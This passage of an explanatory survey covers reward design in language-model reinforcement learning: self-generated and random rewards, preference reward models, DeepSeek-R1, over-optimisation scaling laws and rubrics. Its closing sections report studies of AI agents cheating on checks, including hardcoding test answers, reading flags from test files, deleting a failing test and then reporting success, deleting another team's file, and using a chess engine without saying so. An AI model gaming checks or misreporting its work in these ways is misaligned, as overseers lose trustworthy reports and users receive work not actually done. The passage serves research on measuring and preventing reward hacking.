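If the chain of thought raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is 0.69, and if the probability drops from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't see the chain of thought. Updating the copy without any delay would push the rewards towards zero, while freezing it would soon leave it too far behind the model for a useful comparison.

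For each context, the model writes 16 chains of thought, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose four of them earn −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. The last one becomes more likely even though it makes the prediction worse, because it does the least harm. Repeated updates can make the model's reasoning less harmful and eventually useful.

The researchers ran RLP on 32 H100 GPUs and computed the reward for one randomly chosen token per document. They trained the Qwen models on a billion tokens. For Nemotron-Nano-12B, they used 250 million tokens and started from a version that had already been trained on 19.8 trillion. The table gives average scores on maths and science tests, and the tests differed somewhat between models. Post-training here means training on worked solutions, then on maths problems with answers checked by a program.

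| Model | Without RLP | With RLP | Without RLP, after post-training | With RLP, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.3% | 36.0% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B | 42.8% | 61.3% | 65.3% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.7% | 65.0% | not reported | not reported |

RLP's lead shrank after post-training, from 5.7 points to 3.2 on the small Qwen model and from 18.5 to 2.8 on Nemotron, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding. Post-training apparently provides much of the same benefit. The smaller lead still matters because it remained after both versions had the same post-training.

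RLP takes more computation per token than ordinary pretraining because the model has to write so much. The researchers estimate that RLP on 170 million tokens takes as much computation as ordinary pretraining on 6 billion. At equal computation, the small Qwen model averaged 43.4% with RLP and 38.0% with ordinary pretraining. RLP also beat RPT's reward at equal computation, by 42.9% to 35.7%. However, the chains of thought had to be long. With a limit of 64 tokens, the average fell to 11.5%, below the untrained model's 34.0%, while a limit of 2,048 tokens gave 42.2%.

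*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies a similar idea to longer passages, using the next segment of unlabelled text as the right answer.

### Could rewards replace ordinary pretraining?

RPT and RLP both start from models already trained by ordinary next-token prediction. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues for using rewards from the beginning to train models to reason. Its main analogy is with Go, where AlphaGo first imitated human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself and became stronger.

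Language models, like AlphaGo, first learn to imitate human examples and are then trained with reinforcement learning. Most text gives results without the thinking behind them, so a model may learn surface patterns that later reinforcement learning can't undo. Han and colleagues propose starting with artificial tasks that use a small vocabulary, then transferring the reasoning skills to language. They would also keep knowledge in a separate memory so that the model can apply the same reasoning to new facts.

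Han and colleagues tested the Go part of the argument on a 9-by-9 board. An agent trained only on reward won every game against one that had only imitated experts. Against agents that imitated experts first and then trained on reward, it won 66% of games when those agents had a weak KL penalty for departing from the imitated policy, and 92% when the penalty was stronger. Much of the disadvantage of imitating first therefore came from the penalty. Han and colleagues accept that without it, and with unlimited training, both approaches could reach the same policy. They defend the comparison by pointing out that language models trained without such a penalty tend to produce gibberish that scores well.

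The analogy is weaker at the start of training. Even two Go players who move at random produce a winner, so a beginner gets an informative reward from the first game. A model that picks randomly from 40,000 tokens has about one chance in $10^{46}$ of writing a particular ten-token answer. The artificial tasks are meant to solve this problem, but Han and colleagues leave open which tasks would work and how the skills would transfer.

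Their language-model experiment doesn't test training from scratch either, because it started with a pretrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training it on reward to pick out perpendicular vectors raised its score on new questions from 89% to 93%. A copy trained first on questions with bare answers, then on reward, scored 80%. It had learned to answer immediately, so there were no reasoning steps for the reward to improve. This is a good argument against training on bare answers, but the best model had also had ordinary pretraining.

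### Rewards from the model's own answers

Other methods need questions but no answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, let the model vote. It answers a question many times, the program treats the most common answer as correct, and every response with that answer earns 1:

`reward = 1 if answer == most_common(answers) else 0`

The next table shows three cases with eight sampled answers each. The program isn't given the correct answer, which is always 12. The last column shows values after three ideal updates with a KL weight of 1, each starting from the previous result. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives this kind of update, which here multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e$, or about 2.72.

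| Sampled answers | Most common answer | Rewards that are right | Its share before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 9, 15, 20 | 12 | 8 of 8 | 63% → 97% |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 12, 12, 15, 20 | 9 | 2 of 8 | 50% → 95% |
| 9, 9, 7, 15, 20, 31, 44, 50 | 9 | 6 of 8 | 25% → 87% |

In the second case, the model's correct answers fall from 25% to 2%. In the third, most rewards are right by luck, because wrong answers that lose the vote earn 0, as they should. Zuo and colleagues use this to explain why TTRL worked on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. At the start of training, the vote found the correct answer only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were right. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because in a case like the third, training still encourages only a wrong answer.

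Zuo and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME test from 12.9% to 40.2% by training it on the test questions without their answers. On another maths benchmark, it did nearly as well as a copy trained on the same questions with the correct answers. The models could also become more accurate than their own initial votes, since better answers during training led to better votes. But the method depends on what the model already knows. A smaller Qwen model gained 45 points on the easiest level of one benchmark and 17 on the hardest.

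Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward confidence instead of agreement. Their method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal:

$$r = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j\in V}\log\bigl(|V|\;p(j\mid q,o_{<i})\bigr)$$

where $o$ is the response to question $q$, and $V$ is the vocabulary. Other methods reward low entropy. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the two measures compare as follows.

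| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |

These rewards encourage a model to write what it finds predictable, unlike curiosity rewards, which encourage an agent to seek what it can't predict. Rewarding predictable text can help if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

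Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems. Its score on the MATH500 test rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with Intuitor, and to 63.6% with rewards for correct answers. On a programming test, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while rewards for correct maths answers gave no improvement. Some of the benefit of such training may be basic fluency, since a smaller model that had mostly produced repetitive text went from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH500 with Intuitor.

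### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues tested whether these rewards keep working as training continues. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 maths problems, using majority voting as the reward. At first the model matched or beat a copy trained on the correct answers, but later its accuracy fell even as its answers became more consistent. They tried different settings for voting, self-certainty and three other confidence rewards, and nearly all runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

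The rewards failed in different ways:

- Voting and self-certainty declined slowly.
- A reward for the probability of the whole response led to very short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35, but a hundred have only 0.00003.
- Rewards for low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

He and colleagues trace all of these to one mechanism, which they call sharpening. The reward strengthens whatever the model already prefers, so it helps only where confidence correlates with correctness. They trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward. Its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems, and it became more certain on the other 22.

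The model remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. This may help explain TTRL's success, since it trained on one small benchmark at a time. Surprisingly, training on 32 problems where the votes were almost all wrong still improved scores on other tests. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model too little to damage its general abilities, though this explains the lack of harm better than it explains the higher scores.

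They also found that models that took longer to collapse gained more from later training on correct answers. They propose using time to collapse to choose a model, which they say takes little compute and needs no answer labels. However, they define collapse by how often the voted rewards match the true ones, and checking that requires labels.

Several methods try to make voting more reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers before a popular mistake can spread. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a voted answer only when agreement is strong and trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards information about less common answers, one of which may be correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels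 in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) says the lack of a formal account of when self-generated labels are reliable still hinders the design of better methods.

He and colleagues expect more from rewards that don't depend on the model's confidence, including those computed from raw text. They also had a model check its own solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, where checking is much easier than solving. Accuracy kept improving even though the model briefly exploited mistakes in its own checks. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only one puzzle and two small models.

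### Why random rewards can help

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, while with correct rewards it rose by 29.1 points. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on newer competition problems.

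Random rewards treat right and wrong answers alike on average, so the improvement must come from something else. Shao and colleagues attribute it to a rule in GRPO, the training algorithm, that limits how much each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Random updates may therefore strengthen the model's existing habits. This Qwen model already tended to write code as part of its reasoning, and responses with code were more often correct. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code from about 65% to over 90%.

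Another explanation is that the model had seen the test before. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that neither explanation is enough, and that training on random rewards does less damage to a more accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers for those rewards to encourage.

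In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems to avoid leaked test questions. They trained versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its development. The table gives average gains in percentage points.

| Saved version | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining | +79.5 | +4.3 |
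| Start of the next stage, with more task-focused text | not given here | +26.8 |

The last gain averaged 26.8 points over eight runs, but it came from four of them, which rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 versions from that later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. Picking out a good run requires checking its answers, which takes task labels.

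Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They conclude that the prompt draws out abilities the model already has, and that such training sometimes makes those abilities easier to use. A fair test of any label-free reward should therefore compare it with a random reward, using questions written after the model was trained.

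## When are language models trained on programmed checks, and when on learned reward models?

Developers use programmed checks when a program can tell whether an answer is right, as in maths and coding, and learned reward models when quality is a matter of judgement, as in writing and giving advice. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used both for its model R1. Models can exploit flaws in either kind of reward. Long training against a learned reward tends to produce answers that score well without being better. In a July 2026 test of 22 models, more than a third of the passes on a programmed check involved cheating.

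### Scores from comparisons

A preference reward model learns from pairs of answers. A person, or sometimes another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number instead of text, and it learns to give the better answer the higher number. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, give the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$:

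$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward model's score. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people made:

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\bigr)$$

Suppose the model scores $A$ at 1.2 and $B$ at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that people prefer $A$ is 0.69. If they do, the loss is 0.37. If they prefer $B$, the loss is 1.17, and training moves the two scores more than twice as strongly.

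Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the differences between scores. A score of 1.2 therefore means only that an answer is probably better than one that scores 0.4, not that it is good. The trained model can, however, score any answer to any prompt. Dou and colleagues point out that annotators apply different standards, good comparisons are expensive, and the scores become unreliable for answers unlike those in the training data.

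### Checks that a program can run

A programmed check needs something definite to test. For a maths problem it can be the correct final answer, and for a programming problem a set of tests:

`reward = 1 if final_answer(response) == correct_answer else 0`

`reward = 1 if all(passes(program, test) for test in tests) else 0`

A check against a correct reference doesn't reward a mistake for being common, as a vote among the model's own answers can. But it covers only the result, so a solution with two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers have extended such checks to counting objects and reading text in images, but that the checks always need a correct answer that a program can verify. They therefore can't be used to grade a letter of condolence, which has no such answer.

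Building a good check can take a lot of work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's researchers made tests for 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that don't publish their own. A language model wrote programs that generated test inputs. The researchers then used submissions known to be correct to remove faulty tests, and kept tests that exposed errors in submissions known to be wrong. Although a model helped write the check, it ran as a fixed program during training.

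### DeepSeek's choice

The researchers first trained R1-Zero on programmed checks alone. They started from a model with only ordinary pretraining and trained it with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted terms, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers, and its score on the AIME 2024 maths problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

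They left learned reward models out of this training because, in their experience, models learn to hack such rewards when reinforcement learning runs at a large scale. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly on writing and open-ended questions. For R1, the researchers added a handcrafted reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered performance on code.

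For general requests, the researchers trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept the better and worse answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to prefer long ones. The safety model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It scored both the reasoning and the final summary that users read, while the helpfulness model scored only the summary.

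R1's last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, and the researchers used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because they had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems from the site Codeforces.

| Test | R1-Zero, checks only | R1 before the last stage | Final R1 |
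|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Checks alone were nearly enough for the maths problems but left R1-Zero far behind on general requests. The last stage helped most with general requests, but it combined checks with learned rewards, so the gain from the learned rewards can't be separated out in the table. A GPT-4 model judged the answers on both general tests, and the helpfulness model had been trained on judgements made with ArenaHard's prompt format. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect the preferences of language-model judges more than those of people.

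### How over-optimisation grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this kind of hacking in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more preference labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons and then optimised language models against the proxies.

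They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

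Here $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation eats into it. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
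| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The proxy score of the chosen answer rises all the way down the table, so it does not reveal the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

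Random error in the proxy explains part of the pattern. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the noise varies as much as the gold reward, only half of any gain in the proxy score reflects a higher gold reward. The other half comes from picking answers whose noise happens to be high. But under this model the gold reward would keep rising, just more slowly than the proxy score. Since the measured curves turned down, some of the proxies' errors must have been worse than independent noise, for example by being largest among the answers with the highest scores.

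Some training methods skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not remove the decline in win rates.

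Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the largest possible gain is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data has a simple cause. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about the rest, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every answer is relevant, the exact version of this bound rises from 3.8 standard deviations at 600 comparisons to 5.2 at 300,000.

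The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. When the labels were free of noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. As a rule of thumb, doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising the KL limit by only about 0.7. Like the 2022 study, this one used a model in place of people. It selected or reweighted answers without training a policy.

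### Pretraining the reward model

If comparisons bring such slowly growing returns, a reward model might benefit from learning something useful before it sees any. Dou and colleagues' method, POLAR, applies pretraining and fine-tuning to the reward model itself:

1. The program collects answers from a large pool of different language models.
2. For each prompt, it takes two answers from one model and one from another model.
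3. The reward model learns to give a higher score to the pair from the same model than to the mixed pair.
4. In fine-tuning, people rank three answers to a prompt. The best one serves as the reference, and the reward model learns to give the second-best a higher score against it than the worst.
5. When a policy trains, the reward model compares each of its answers with a reference answer and gives more reward for a closer match.

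The first three steps need no preference labels. They make sense because ideal training with a KL penalty reweights the initial policy exponentially by reward. Solving for the reward gives a measure of how much more likely an answer is under the desired policy than under the initial one. A model that can tell policies apart has therefore learned much of what a reward model needs, whatever people prefer.

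POLAR's 7-billion-parameter version agreed with preference labels 81.0% of the time on science and technical tasks, compared with 54.8% for strong existing reward models. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. It also beat WorldPM, a reward model about ten times its size, by 5.8 points on average. Using POLAR to train Llama 3.1 8B raised the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%, and using it to train Qwen2.5-32B raised that model's average from 64.5% to 70.5%.

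Part of this advantage may come from the reference answer, which a conventional reward model doesn't use. Every training prompt needs a good reference, much as a programmed check needs a correct answer. POLAR can give partial credit to an answer worded differently from the reference, but it might undervalue a good answer that takes an unusual approach.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes another way to build a general judge. Its 27-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-GRM, first writes principles that suit the request, then a critique of the answers, and then the scores. Because the principles and scores can vary between samples, the program draws several in parallel and combines their scores by vote. Adding another reward model improved the results beyond simple voting. In comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters, the researchers found that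 drawing more samples from DeepSeek-GRM could improve performance more than switching to a larger judge. The drawback is that every reward requires several written critiques.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of requirements, often weighted, and a language model judges which ones an answer meets. This lets people choose the criteria instead of leaving them to the model. The scoring is learned, but the criteria are handcrafted when a person writes them.

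A rubric for a question about a painkiller might give 5 points for stating the maximum daily dose and warning about alcohol, 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and 2 for staying under 150 words. Suppose an answer omits only the alcohol warning. A strict judge gives it no points for the half-met first requirement, for a total of 5 out of 10. A lenient judge gives it all 10, so training on that judge's scores doesn't reward a model for adding the warning.

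*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes two uses for rubrics. They make reinforcement learning possible on tasks that no program can check, and they can improve training where programmed checks exist, for example by penalising faulty steps that lead to a correct answer. The survey cites work in which combining programmed checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has the judge compare two answers using criteria adapted to that pair under general rules for writing criteria.

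Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable rubrics are as rewards in medicine and science. They trained models on one judge's scores and evaluated the results with a panel of three frontier models from different families. With a weak training judge, the reward rose a lot, but the panel's scores did not improve as much. The trained models increasingly exploited a few of the judge's mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement, treating a hint as an explicit statement, or crediting text that was merely on topic. A stronger judge made this much less common but did not eliminate it.

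A better judge can't fix flaws in the rubric. Even strong judges that followed the rubrics sometimes favoured answers that judges without rubrics considered worse overall. The answers became more complete and mentioned more of the listed items, but became less accurate, less concise and less relevant, probably because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the false or pointless statements it should leave out.

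### Cheating on checks

A programmed check has no tastes to exploit, but it can still be incomplete. Suppose the tests for a function that finds the median use only the lists 1, 2, 3 and 4, 6. This program passes both:

`def median(xs): return {(1, 2, 3): 2, (4, 6): 5}[tuple(xs)]`

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told AI agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

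In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, which a model passed by submitting the right secret string, called a flag. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the tasks honestly only 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some models looked up published solutions, and others read the flag from the test system's files. Strict instructions and a threat of failure reduced the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under these instructions, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

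Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often agents built on 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which its agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the same test.

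| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because each variant was repeated only five times. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test also counts behavior other than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

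Cheating rates from different tests aren't comparable, partly because researchers detect cheating in different ways. The UK AI Security Institute has a language model read each agent's reasoning and actions. The institute treats its figures as minimums because this monitor can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks and automatically records when an agent uses one, so it doesn't need a judge.

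The wording of a task also matters. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked GPT-6 Astra to show its ability at chess, and the model used a chess program in all 20 attempts without disclosing it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help, the model used the program in none of five attempts. The first result may therefore have been partly a misunderstanding, although that doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the program.

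Rates in ordinary use can be much lower than in tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete.

### What cheating rates reveal about the training reward

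Cheating rates are the most direct evidence of what a check would reinforce if it were used as a training reward. In Kouremetis's test, models on average solved 26.1% of tasks honestly, passed 15.4% by cheating and failed the rest. The check gives honest and dishonest passes the same reward. If training made all passing attempts more likely by the same factor, failures would disappear, leaving about 63% honest solutions and 37% cheats. In real training, the share of cheats could be higher if cheating is easier to learn.

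We can't tell from the rates which reward taught a model to cheat. Gemini 4 Neon cheats far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google might have achieved that with better checks, penalties for cheating, a learned reward for honesty, or a change unrelated to rewards. A high rate also doesn't show that programmed checks are worse than learned judges. The agent in Zhang's example could have fooled both, because the test it deleted could no longer fail, and a judge that read only the final report would have thought the job was finished.

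To separate these causes, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different rewards and measure cheating in each, as Luo and colleagues did with the drawer. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026, which Faisal mentions, is a step in this direction. Models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misbehaviour. This links the training reward to later conduct, but it doesn't compare programmed checks with learned reward models.
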